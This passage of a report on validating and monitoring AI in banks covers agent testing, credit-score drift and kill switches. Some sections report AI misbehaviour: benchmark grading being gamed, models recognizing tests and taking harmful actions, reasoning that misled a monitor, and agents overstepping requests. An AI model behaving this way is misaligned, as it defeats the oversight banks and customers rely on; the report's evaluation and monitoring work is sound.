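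Testers need to rehearse the full reversal of an action, because a refund may also have closed a dispute, triggered a letter and changed a fraud score. If the customer has already withdrawn the money, the bank may not recover it. The bank should remove irreversible actions from the agent's permissions or require human approval for them. It should use monitoring to check whether employees can stop the agent quickly in daily use.

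### Faults in the tests themselves

An agent may score poorly because the test is flawed. The original τ-bench, the customer-service test that τ-Banking builds on, had 50 airline tasks. Other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. According to *J-tau* (2026), the revised version still contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single fixed answer.

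Faults in a benchmark can also raise an agent's score. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to find 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. The auditor obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. Some flaws let the agent reach the answers, and others let it alter what the grading program read. Repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound.

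A bank's own test can have the same weaknesses. The validator should keep the expected outcomes and the grading program where the agent cannot reach them, and read the final state directly from the database. The validator can also grade an agent that does nothing. If 30% of the test disputes should end with no change to the database, that agent scores 30%, and the bank should compare every other score with that baseline.

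Someone also has to read the failed runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures and sorted them into agent errors, grader errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. A fair rule from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) is that the agent is at fault only if its instructions, its files or standard knowledge of the field contained everything it needed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a task that is run many times and fails every time as a warning sign of a broken test. If the agent always fails a class of disputes, the bank should check that the expected answers are right before sending the whole class to employees.

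### When a model recognizes the test

Even a sound test predicts little if the agent behaves differently once it recognizes that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, these results do not show that they notice tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

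The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites another experiment, on open models, in which the effect was small at most. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

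A model that recognizes a test does not always act more carefully. When Anthropic simulated the security incidents, its two newest models took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and did so only after stating that the setting was fake. Because they were right, the result does not show what they would do in a real setting.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed real use with simulated tools and had another model try to pick out the real run. With a basic simulator, the simulated run passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. Adding material, including a database of past tool responses, raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. *ANCHOR* (2026) added realistic office files and internal applications to its tests, and a score for how far an agent went beyond its request rose from 29.6 to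 55.2. A bare test can therefore understate how much an agent oversteps. Banks have an advantage because their closed disputes contain real typing errors, missing receipts and contradictory dates. After launch, a bank can keep the agent's limits low for the first few hundred live cases and compare its refund rate on them with the rate in testing.

### Agents in groups

The bank might use separate agents to investigate, decide and pay. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a group of agents behaves as safely as a single agent built on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide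 how to balance the two goals. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran most setups about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, teams using the same model scored only 3 points lower than the single agent on safety. A bank therefore cannot use tests of one agent, or of a team on a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

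Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice harm or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but the link was weaker for the recommender. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole product and free to change any part of it.

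All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved payments, so a bank would have to test the remedy on its own agents. The validator could put the wrong card number into the investigating agent's report and count how often any later agent stops the refund, first without an agent responsible for the whole case and then with one.

### Proposals for measuring agent risk in banks

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure or control the risk of agents, but few have tested them on data. None of the proposals below comes with results from a working bank.

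| Source | What it proposes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety | Tests of 15 models on airline service and general office tasks |
| Shi and colleagues | Success on bank service tasks, over one run and over four | Tests of several models on 97 simulated tasks |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | A score for autonomy, a map of which agents depend on which, and an alarm for changed reasoning | A simulation with 17 invented agents |
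| Nagaraj and Lee | Expected harm from one agent or many | Mathematical proofs with illustrative numbers |
| Kurshan and colleagues | Four layers of automated oversight | Argument and one case study of simulated trading |

The map that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose would help with the dispute team because it shows which agents rely on the investigator. When one agent fails validation, their system blocks every agent that depends on it. In the simulation, one failure blocked six agents and left ten running. That outcome follows from the rule itself, so it shows that the program works but not that the rule is wise. A bank might prefer to have employees take over the six agents' work. The alarm compares an agent's written reasoning with earlier samples, which calls for caution because written reasoning misled a monitor in Anthropic's incidents.

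*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of automated controls, placed beside each model, within each firm, at regulators and at independent auditors. The regulators' layer could detect patterns that no single bank can see, such as agents at several firms learning to manipulate a market together, but it would require banks to share data continuously. The paper gives no error rates for any layer.

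Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks already use for loan losses. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. For a single agent, expected harm is:

probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An error's blast radius is how far its harm spreads. Suppose the dispute agent handles 100,000 cases a year and wrongly refunds $150 in one case out of 500. Each error affects one account, so the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Suppose also that once in 100,000 cases, a corrupted merchant record leads to wrong $150 refunds on 5,000 accounts. That adds an expected $750,000 a year, although the fault would probably not appear in a test of several thousand ordinary cases. If the $20,000 daily limit applies and employees find the fault within a day, the $750,000 falls to $20,000.

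Nagaraj and Lee prove that detecting harm afterward cannot replace prevention when an action is irreversible. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the action in time. A bank can make time to review refunds by holding each one for an hour before the money leaves. Their other main result is that when many agents are built on the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once, and adding more agents does not reduce the risk.

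The formula needs accurate inputs, and data from real deployments may be slow to arrive. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that banks' claims about adopting AI deserve skepticism, partly because there is no clear definition. Until better data exist, a bank can estimate the probability from its own repeated runs, the severity from its refund amounts, and the largest blast radius from its payment system's limits.

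## Monitoring AI systems in use

Before launch, the bank could test its dispute agent and credit score only on past and simulated cases. Once they are live, every working day produces evidence about how they perform on real customers. Monitoring means routinely collecting and checking that evidence.

### What monitoring can replace

In the April guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept outcomes analysis that a bank performs as part of its monitoring. If staff already recalculate the credit score's calibration and AUC every month, a validator who repeats the calculations once a year adds little. The validator can instead check that the monthly figures are right, for instance by recomputing one month from the raw records.

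Monitoring cannot replace a review of whether the design suits the purpose. The credit score estimates the chance of default within 24 months. Suppose the lending division starts to offer five-year loans. The score may still predict 24-month defaults well, and every metric may stay within its limits, even though the profitability of the new loans depends on defaults in years three to five. Someone has to notice that the bank now needs a different prediction.

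The usual checks on whether a bank's customers have changed have a similar limitation. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that these checks miss causes outside the model. For example, a model that predicts who will accept a sales offer can look stable while the employee who makes the calls drives customers away.

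### From a log to a decision

Monitoring only protects the bank if a recorded fact can lead to a decision. The table follows that chain for the credit score.

| Link | Example | What the bank needs | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Each application's inputs, score, decision and model version | Storage that keeps the inputs as the model received them | Staff later overwrite an income with a corrected figure |
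| Metric | Share of applicants in each debt band | A scheduled calculation, and an identifier that joins each loan to its later outcome | The calculation skips records with missing fields |
| Threshold | The size of shift that needs attention | A baseline from validation and a written reason for the limit | A manager raises the limit after every alarm |
| Alarm | A message to a named analyst | A duty roster and a deadline for replying | The message goes to a mailbox nobody reads |
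| Investigation | The analyst traces the shift to a price-comparison website | Access to the records and knowledge of the model | The analyst closes the case without finding a cause |
| Restriction or shutdown | Loan officers decide all applications from that website | Authority, a working switch and a fallback | Nobody knows who may give the order |

Practitioners report problems at several of these links. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects views from three workshops and 87 papers. Participants described logs scattered across systems, missing baselines, and uncertainty about what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report does not measure how common these problems are.

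A broken monitoring chain is easy to mistake for a healthy model, because neither produces alarms. The bank can set a separate alarm for when data stop arriving. It can also occasionally feed in a deliberately altered batch of applications and check that the right analyst responds.

### Drift in inputs, outputs and outcomes

Drift is change over time, and how quickly staff can see it depends on what has changed.

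| What drifts | Example | When staff can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new website brings in younger applicants | Within days or weeks |
| Outputs | The share of applicants the score refuses rises from 20% to 26% | Within days or weeks |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | In a recession, people with the same income and debts default twice as often | When loans start to go bad, and fully only after 24 months |

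Comparing inputs with outputs helps locate a fault. If the refusal rate rises but the applicants look the same as before, the analyst should suspect a software change. But averages can hide drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two inputs that shift in opposite directions, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it, so the average prediction barely changes.

Some drift is only a change in measurement. In another of their examples, a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign. A model that counts recent credit enquiries then rates the whole population as riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

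Many real distribution shifts are harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should depend on whether the model's performance has become significantly worse, since a model can remain accurate on a changed population. This test is better when outcomes arrive promptly. Lenders have to wait to learn whether borrowers repay, so they also monitor the model's inputs.

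### The population stability index

The most widely used measure of input drift in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. Staff divide an input into bins and compare each bin's share of current applicants with its share when the developers built the model:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. Here the input is the applicant's existing debt:

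| Existing debt | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 | 1% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 | 10% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **0.063** | |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The PSI of 0.063 therefore counts as no substantial change. But if the bank lends to all these applicants, defaults per 10,000 loans rise from 400 to 490, which costs an extra $648,000 at $7,200 per default. The model may predict those defaults correctly, because it takes each applicant's debt into account, but the lending managers would still want to know about the increase.

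Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the default rate doubles in every bin. Defaults rise from 400 to 800, but the PSI is zero because the formula does not use outcomes. If the shares also shift as in the table, defaults reach 980 and the PSI is still 0.063. Narrower bins would not help, and neither would applying the PSI to the scores, since the model gives the same applicants the same scores as before.

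The usual thresholds also do not account for the number of applicants and bins. When nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With 10,000 applicants and three bins, the index would exceed 0.0006 by chance only 5% of the time, so a reading of 0.063 reflects a real shift. With 100 applicants and ten bins, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. If any bin contains no current applicants, the index becomes infinite.

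Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness: with enough data, they flag trivial changes. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, a population of 100,000 customers moves from 50% men to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects stability at any usual significance level. They propose measuring the size of the shift instead, as a weighted average of the standardized change in each bin. For the debt example, their measure gives 0.15, above the 0.1 they suggest as practically significant, so the bank would investigate a shift that the PSI does not flag. They chose that threshold from simulated data, and their measure does not use outcomes either.

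### Outcomes that arrive late or never

While the bank waits 24 months, it can watch for early defaults, but these are easy to misread. The bank can learn of a default within a few months, but it can't confirm that a loan is good until the full period ends. Eight months after making 10,000 loans, staff might know of 100 defaults and no confirmed successes. The default rate is then 100% among loans with a known outcome and 1% among all the loans, and neither figure can be compared with the predicted 4%.

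A fair comparison uses earlier loans at the same age. If 10,000 loans from the year before had produced 60 defaults by month eight, the new loans' default count would be about 3.2 standard deviations higher, allowing for chance in both counts. Missed payments give an even earlier sign of trouble. Neither measure identifies borrowers who pay on time for a year and then lose their jobs.

Some researchers try to monitor models without outcome data. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test that looks for rising errors using only the incoming data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check. In the example of the doubled default rates, such a test cannot detect the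 change if the applicants and their scores look exactly as before.

Lenders never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Monitoring can therefore show that a score has become too lenient, because approved borrowers default, but a score that has become too strict may produce excellent results while the lender turns away good customers.

Published cases of a bank's monitoring catching or missing an AI failure are hard to find. The nearest well-documented example comes from Upstart, a US lending marketplace that uses AI to assess borrowers. According to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), the model detected signs of economic stress in summer 2025 and tightened lending. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter. Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter, and the same number of applications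 would have produced about 69,000 more at the old rate. Lending totaled $2.9 billion instead of the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and Upstart's shares fell by almost 15%.

The company's explanations differed. In its earnings release, Upstart (2025) described the platform as "performing exactly as designed", while its chief executive told investors that the model had been "overreacting". The chief technology officer attributed the behavior partly to external volatility and partly to the model's design and "sampling variance". These explanations can all be true, because a model can work as designed when the design responds too strongly to noise. The fall in the approval rate was output drift, which staff could see at once, but repayments by approved borrowers could not show how many refusals were mistakes. American Banker's account does not mention an internal alarm, so the case illustrates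 a costly false signal rather than a success or failure of monitoring.

A bank can learn about rejected applicants by looking up how they repaid other lenders, but this leaves out people whom every lender refused. It can also approve a few applicants at random from those it would normally reject because of their scores. Suppose it lends to 200 of them, with an average predicted default risk of 15%. It should expect 30 defaults, which would cost $216,000 before counting interest from the borrowers who repay. If only 12 default, that is 3.6 standard deviations below the expected number, and the score probably overstates their risk. Smaller loans would make the experiment cheaper, but people may default on them at a different rate.

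### False alarms and sequential tests

A bank that checks 200 metrics every week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect two false alarms a week, or about 104 a year. Even a single metric checked monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of one. Analysts who repeatedly investigate false alarms may start to investigate less carefully.

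The bank could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% by dividing that 5% among all 10,400 checks. But each check would then require such strong evidence that the bank would miss many real faults. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that simple corrections of this kind are too conservative when successive checks reuse much of the same data.

A sequential test lets staff check for a problem after every new result without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. For the policy assistant, for example, the bank accepts a 5% rate of wrong answers and wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. Experts grade a random sample of answers, and a running total starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the total by 2 (0.10 / 0.05), and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.947 (0.90 / 0.95). The alarm sounds if the total reaches 20.

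As long as 5% of answers are wrong, the total does not grow on average:

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1

The monitor keeps a running score of the evidence that the model's risk has exceeded its limit. The score starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if it reaches 20. While the risk stays within the limit, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching $20, however long they play, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Statisticians call this approach testing by betting, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses it to monitor models whose data may change in unknown ways.

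If the error rate jumps to 10% at the start, the total reaches 20 after roughly 150 answers. If it rises only to 7%, the total tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound, so the bank has to decide in advance how large an increase matters. A good record also slows detection. After 200 answers with a 3% error rate, the total is typically about 0.002, and a jump to 10% then takes roughly 450 more answers to detect. To reduce this delay, the bank could start a new test every month and keep the old ones running. Each new test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so twelve tests produce at most 0.6 false alarms on average.

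Podkopaev and Ramdas use a more general procedure. They calculate an upper bound U on the model's error rate before launch and a lower bound L on its average error rate in use, and raise an alarm when:

L > U + tolerance

They construct L so that it holds at every moment with a chosen probability, not just on one planned date. The procedure also works when outcomes arrive late and in batches, as they do for loans, but it does not shorten the delay.

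### Monitoring generative AI and agents

An expert can grade the policy assistant's answers the same day, so the bank does not have to wait for outcomes. At two minutes each, grading 20 answers every working day takes about 170 hours a year, nearly as much as the yearly validation in the earlier staffing estimate. At that pace, grading the 150 answers in the example takes a week and a half. The sample should be random. Staff should also grade extra answers on dangerous topics such as fraud holds and report those results separately. Complaints are a poor substitute for grading a random sample. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy.

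An AI judge can grade many more answers, provided that experts keep checking its error rates. Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that uses the PPI++ method described earlier to combine correct labels with labels from another model. At each step, it received one answer with a correct label and 15 labeled by the other model. From step 200, the researchers gave the monitored model harder questions, and its average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the correct labels.

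The judge shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. Stronger judges helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450 on average. But the standard setting in these tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a bank that wanted a 5% limit would have to wait longer. Much of the delay arises because the monitor tracks the average error rate since launch, and good early results keep that average low.

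The bank can also ask the assistant the same 100 test questions every morning, much as it resubmits saved applications to a vendor's score. A sudden change in the results points to a change in the system, such as an unannounced vendor update or a damaged search index. If an update makes the assistant fail on 5% of the questions it used to answer correctly, a random set of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Answers also vary between runs, so staff need a few weeks of results to learn how much variation is normal. This check doesn't cover new kinds of questions from employees, and staff have to update the reference answers whenever the policies change.

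The most useful record for an agent is a log of its actions. The dispute agent's log should show, for every refund, the case number, the request to the payment system, the reply, the agent's permissions at the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The payment system should keep its own log, because an agent's record of its own actions can be wrong. Staff can compare the two logs every day and investigate any refund that appears in only one. Both logs contain customers' data, so the bank also needs rules on who may read them and how long to keep them.

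Complete logs let the bank check every action instead of a sample. Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. These need different alarms. Detecting a gradual rise in the refund rate requires a statistical test, but a single refund to a card that did not make the payment should raise an alarm immediately. The corrupted merchant record from the previous section might barely affect the agent's average refund, but a count by merchant would show 20 refunds in an hour for a hotel that normally has two a day.

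### Changes that trigger a new validation

As noted earlier, a bank has to decide in advance which changes are material enough to send a system back to the validators. One possible set of rules is:

| Event | Immediate response | When to validate again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new version of the model | Run the fixed questions on both versions | If the results differ by more than an agreed amount |
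| The bank rewrites the instructions or replaces documents | Rerun the questions that the change could affect | If the system now covers a new subject |
| An agent gets a new tool or a higher limit | Keep the old permissions until testing is complete | Always |
| The bank extends the system to new customers or products | Hold the extension | Always |
| An investigation confirms a fault | Restrict the affected cases | If the cause lies in the design or remains unknown |
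| A manual adjustment to the output stays in place for a year | Ask the owner to justify it | If the model cannot perform acceptably without it |

Small changes can add up without triggering any of these rules. If a vendor's monthly updates each change 0.9% of an agreed set of scores, each update stays under a 1% limit, but together they could change more than a tenth of the scores in a year. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the one it validated as well as with last month's.

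New features need the same attention as new versions. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it hard to keep up with rapid vendor releases and to make sure features added to existing AI products met their policies before use. Switching new features off by default, where the vendor allows it, gives the validator time to look at them.

### Stopping a system and working without it

American Banker's headline that 72% of banks lack AI "kill switches" and failure reporting misrepresents the survey it is based on. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells compliance software and services, ran the survey. The 72% figure is widely quoted and would suggest that most banks could not act on a serious alarm.

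Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals, some of whom may have worked for the same bank. Their institutions ranged from community banks with less than $1 billion in assets to banks with more than $50 billion. The survey asked in which area of AI risk their bank was *least prepared*. Of the respondents, 87 (37.83%) chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 79 (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols, which together make up the 72%.

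The survey does not show how many banks lack shutdown mechanisms, because a banker could choose the kill switch as the weakest area even if the employer had a working one, or choose something else if it had none. The American Banker statement cited earlier, that more than a third of bankers could not say with confidence that they had such mechanisms, goes beyond the question. So does part of Wolters Kluwer's press release, which treats the 34.35% as people reporting that such protocols "aren't in place". Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the web page for the full survey, refers more accurately to "weakest preparedness", and Corporate Compliance Insights also described the result correctly. The answers show that many bankers worry about these two areas. Asking each bank when it last stopped an AI system in a drill, and how long that took, would be more informative.

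Speed matters because automated losses can grow quickly. The consultant Sultan Meghji recounted to American Banker how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program while installing new software in August 2012. The program made millions of mistaken trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. It was ordinary trading software, but an AI agent with access to payments could also repeat an error faster than people can meet to discuss it.

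Meghji recommends first slowing a system down, then restricting it, then requiring human approval and finally stopping it, so that the bank can match its response to the strength of the evidence. When the refund count for one hotel jumps, software can immediately hold that hotel's refunds, because a false alarm would only delay a few customers. Stopping the whole agent disrupts far more cases, so the bank might leave that decision to a named manager, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that the plan should also specify the trigger, the fallback, and who informs the regulator and customers.

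The fallback needs enough capacity to take over the agent's work. At 100,000 disputes a year, the agent handles about 400 each working day. If an employee can handle 20 a day, replacing the agent takes 20 people. A bank that can spare only five will have 1,500 unresolved cases after five working days, and managers will be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault. The bank could train more staff for emergencies or decide in advance which disputes can wait.

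For the credit score, the fallback might be the old fifteen-weight regression, which needs no extra staff. But the developers fitted it to loans from 2019 through 2022, and it will drift like any other model. To avoid replacing a faulty model with one that nobody has tested for years, the bank should keep running the regression on current applications and checking its predictions against outcomes.

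## Automating validation and using AI to do it

Much of the monitoring described in the previous section runs on a schedule without a validator, and banks hope to automate validation in the same way. In the earlier staffing estimate, cutting validation time by 30% freed enough people to cover all of the bank's generative AI. How much time a bank actually saves, and which skills it still has to hire for, depend on what it automates.

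### Fixed tests, drafts and findings

A fixed test is ordinary code that gives the same result every time it runs on the same data. For the credit score, it could recompute calibration for every group of borrowers, resubmit the 299 saved applications to the vendor, or compare the live formula with its specification at every threshold. An experienced validator writes the test once and a junior colleague can then run it on 60 models, but it will find only the kinds of fault the validator thought of.

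A language model can draft a validation report, summarize 200 pages of the developers' documentation or propose tests. This helps most when a validator has never worked with a method and wants a list of the ways it usually fails. The validator still has to recognize a wrong summary or a pointless test.

An AI agent can also reach findings. It might read the developers' evidence, run its own tests and conclude that the score understates risk for the self-employed. If it does this well, it replaces some of the department's scarcest skill, but the bank then has to know how often it is wrong.

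| What the bank automates | What it saves | Skills still needed | Data still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Repeated calculation and comparison | Deciding what to test and what the right answer is | Outcomes joined to the right applications, and a precise specification |
| Drafts and proposed tests | Writing, and some coding and background reading | Spotting errors and useless tests | Complete, current documents |
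| Findings | Possibly some expert analysis | Confirming findings, and noticing what the agent missed | All of the above, plus cases whose faults somebody already knows |

### Crews of agents on public data

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two teams of agents built at the US card issuer Discover, one that builds a model and one that validates it. In the validation team, one agent compares the builders' documentation with a modeling guide, one rebuilds the model, one examines its conceptual soundness, one tests it on altered data, and one writes the report. A judge agent reviews their work and advises a human expert, who assigns every task.

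The study used three public datasets. When the testing agent gave a card-fraud model randomly changed inputs, accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%, because 99.83% of the payments were legitimate. But precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, fell from 97.6% to 54.1%. A loan-default model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1% in the same test. These warnings are useful, but a fixed script could have produced them without a language model.

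An experienced validator might have stopped at the third dataset, on card approvals. Several models predicted bad debts with about 99.9% accuracy, which should raise the same suspicion as the phone-call count in the credit score. During data preparation, the researchers calculated each applicant's total good and bad debt from the payment records that also define a default. If the model received those totals as inputs, it was using bad debt to predict bad debt. Okpala and colleagues instead took the model's stable results on altered data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

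The loan dataset contains a smaller puzzle. The paper gives 1 as the code for default and puts 78% of borrowers in that class. But the model had a precision of 97.2% and caught 72.4% of defaults, so if d is the default rate, its errors should be:

0.276d + 0.724d × (0.028 / 0.972) ≈ 0.297d

An accuracy of 93.4% means an error rate of 6.6%, which makes d about 22%. The paper's text probably swaps the labels. A few lines of fixed code would catch this minor slip.

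Okpala and colleagues checked the agents' outputs themselves and judged them consistent and accurate. They didn't plant faults or bring in outside validators, so the results don't show how many faults the agents would miss. An AI also wrote the modeling guide, and the agent that trained each model and the agent that rebuilt it both ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Published trials that count how many faults working validators catch with such agents are hard to find.

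### Crediting an agent only for what fixed tests miss

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) objects in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that the Discover study never compared its validation team with an ordinary automated workflow. A bank that introduces an agent usually also organizes its records and automates routine tests. If it then compares the result with its old manual practice, it credits the agent with the gains from all three changes.

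The paper therefore separates three stages. P0 is the bank's current practice. P1 adds versioned records, compulsory fixed tests and a set sequence of steps. People make every approval in P1, and it uses no language model. P2 adds one task for an agent, which may propose findings and tests but may not waive a test, set a fault's severity or approve a model. The bank can remove the agent without changing P1.

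Comparing P1 with P0 measures the value of ordinary automation, and comparing P2 with P1 measures the value of the agent. The agent gets credit for detection only when it finds a fault that P1 does not report. Explaining a reported fault well or drafting the finding faster counts as hours saved. Missing and invalid answers count as missed faults.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring on six versions of an invented scorecard that estimates default risk from credit utilization and approves anyone who scores at least 550. In one version, a wrong weight gives a heavy card user 561 points instead of 536, which turns a refusal into an approval. In another, the live code puts borrowers at exactly 80% utilization in the wrong band. This understates their risk by 4.6 percentage points but changes no decision, so a test that compared only approvals and refusals would miss the error. P1 reports both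 errors. It also reports that the developers' test plan never covered the 80% boundary.

P1 reports nothing about two other faults. In one version, the developers call the calibration acceptable although the model predicted 20 defaults in a segment that had 45. In another, a study of a district-based input counts applicants by district but doesn't break them down by group or give evidence of how the input affects who gets approved. The last two versions have no faults, though one contains harmless changes that a careless reviewer might report as faults.

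**No AI agent took part in this study.** The answers came from five scripted policies, simple rules that each imitate one kind of reviewer:

| Policy | Simple score, out of 6 cases | Faults found, out of 5 | Unreported faults found, out of 2 | What the fuller scoring exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 6 | 5 | 2 | Nothing wrong |
| Repeats P1's results | 4 | 3 | 0 | No detection of its own |
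| Escalates every case | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences | 4 | 3 | 0 | False alarms on 9 of 14 decoys |
| Believes the developers | 4 | 3 | 0 | Endorsed all 3 false statements |

The four flawed policies all get 4 out of 6 on simple scoring, and all three faults they find come from P1. They appear to reach that score in different ways. The policy that repeats P1 is right about the two clean cases and the two with reported faults, while the policy that escalates everything is right about only the four faulty cases. A bank that bought an agent based on its simple score could not tell which policy the agent followed.

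After each round, if ordinary code could catch something an agent found, the bank adds a fixed test for it. The agent that found it gets a one-time credit, and the next round starts from a stronger P1. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a calibration check for each segment, P1 began to report the 45 defaults. Under simple scoring, the score of the policy that only repeats P1 rose from 4 to 5, although the policy had not changed.

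The same person wrote the cases, the policies and the scoring rules, so the result shows only that the scoring can distinguish behaviors it was designed to distinguish, not how a real agent would perform. In a planned pilot, an agent would review 24 submissions, two from each of 12 private families of cases, and two validators would grade its answers without knowing which setup produced them. The pilot fails if fewer than 20 answers are structurally complete, if agreement between the validators (kappa) is below 0.60, if they cannot independently score more than 90% of the material, or if grading an answer typically takes more than 30 minutes. Even with no failures across 12 independent families, the failure rate could be as high as about 22%, by the zero-failure formula.

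### Nine faults behind a perfect test record

Automated validation can miss defects. Three earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's own test suite passed all their checks while the evaluation contained nine defects.

| Version | Checks passed | Defects the checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | Wording in the records hinted at the answer. A correctly formatted response counted as correct, whatever it said. The live formula reused the reference code, so both would make the same mistake. |
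| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | Agents got credit for faults that P1 had reported. False alarms and needless requests cost nothing. The tests left out some boundary and invalid inputs. The comparison program never ran the code it was supposed to test. The file checker silently repaired a tampered file. |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | Missing and invalid answers dropped out of the miss rate. |

A comparison that never runs the new code will always pass, and a dashboard would show the same green light as for a sound model. The dropped answers are harder to notice. Suppose an agent finds the calibration fault but returns an unreadable answer about the district study. It has missed one of the two unreported faults, but if the unreadable answer is left out of the count, the agent appears to have missed none.

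The current suite has 64 checks. To test them, Ahmadi Achachlouei reintroduced the old defects in 16 deliberately broken versions. The suite now rejects all 16, although three passed until new checks targeted them. Some faults still pass all 64 checks, including a change log that reveals the answer by mentioning a "superseded parameter table", which contains no forbidden word, and two similar hints.

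A bank can check its fixed tests by putting a wrong weight into a copy of the credit-scoring model, just as it can check its monitoring by feeding it altered applications. Choosing the errors again takes a person who knows how models fail.

### How many hours an agent must save

The paper also proposes an economic test. Let C be the fixed cost of the agent, N the number of reviews it will assist, c the extra cost per review apart from labor, and r the cost of an hour of staff time. The agent breaks even if each review saves an average of:

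hours saved = (C/N + c) / r

With a fixed cost of $100,000, a further $100 per review and staff at $150 an hour:

| Reviews | Calculation | Hours each review must save |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ($10,000 + $100) / $150 | 67.3 |
| 20 | ($5,000 + $100) / $150 | 34.0 |
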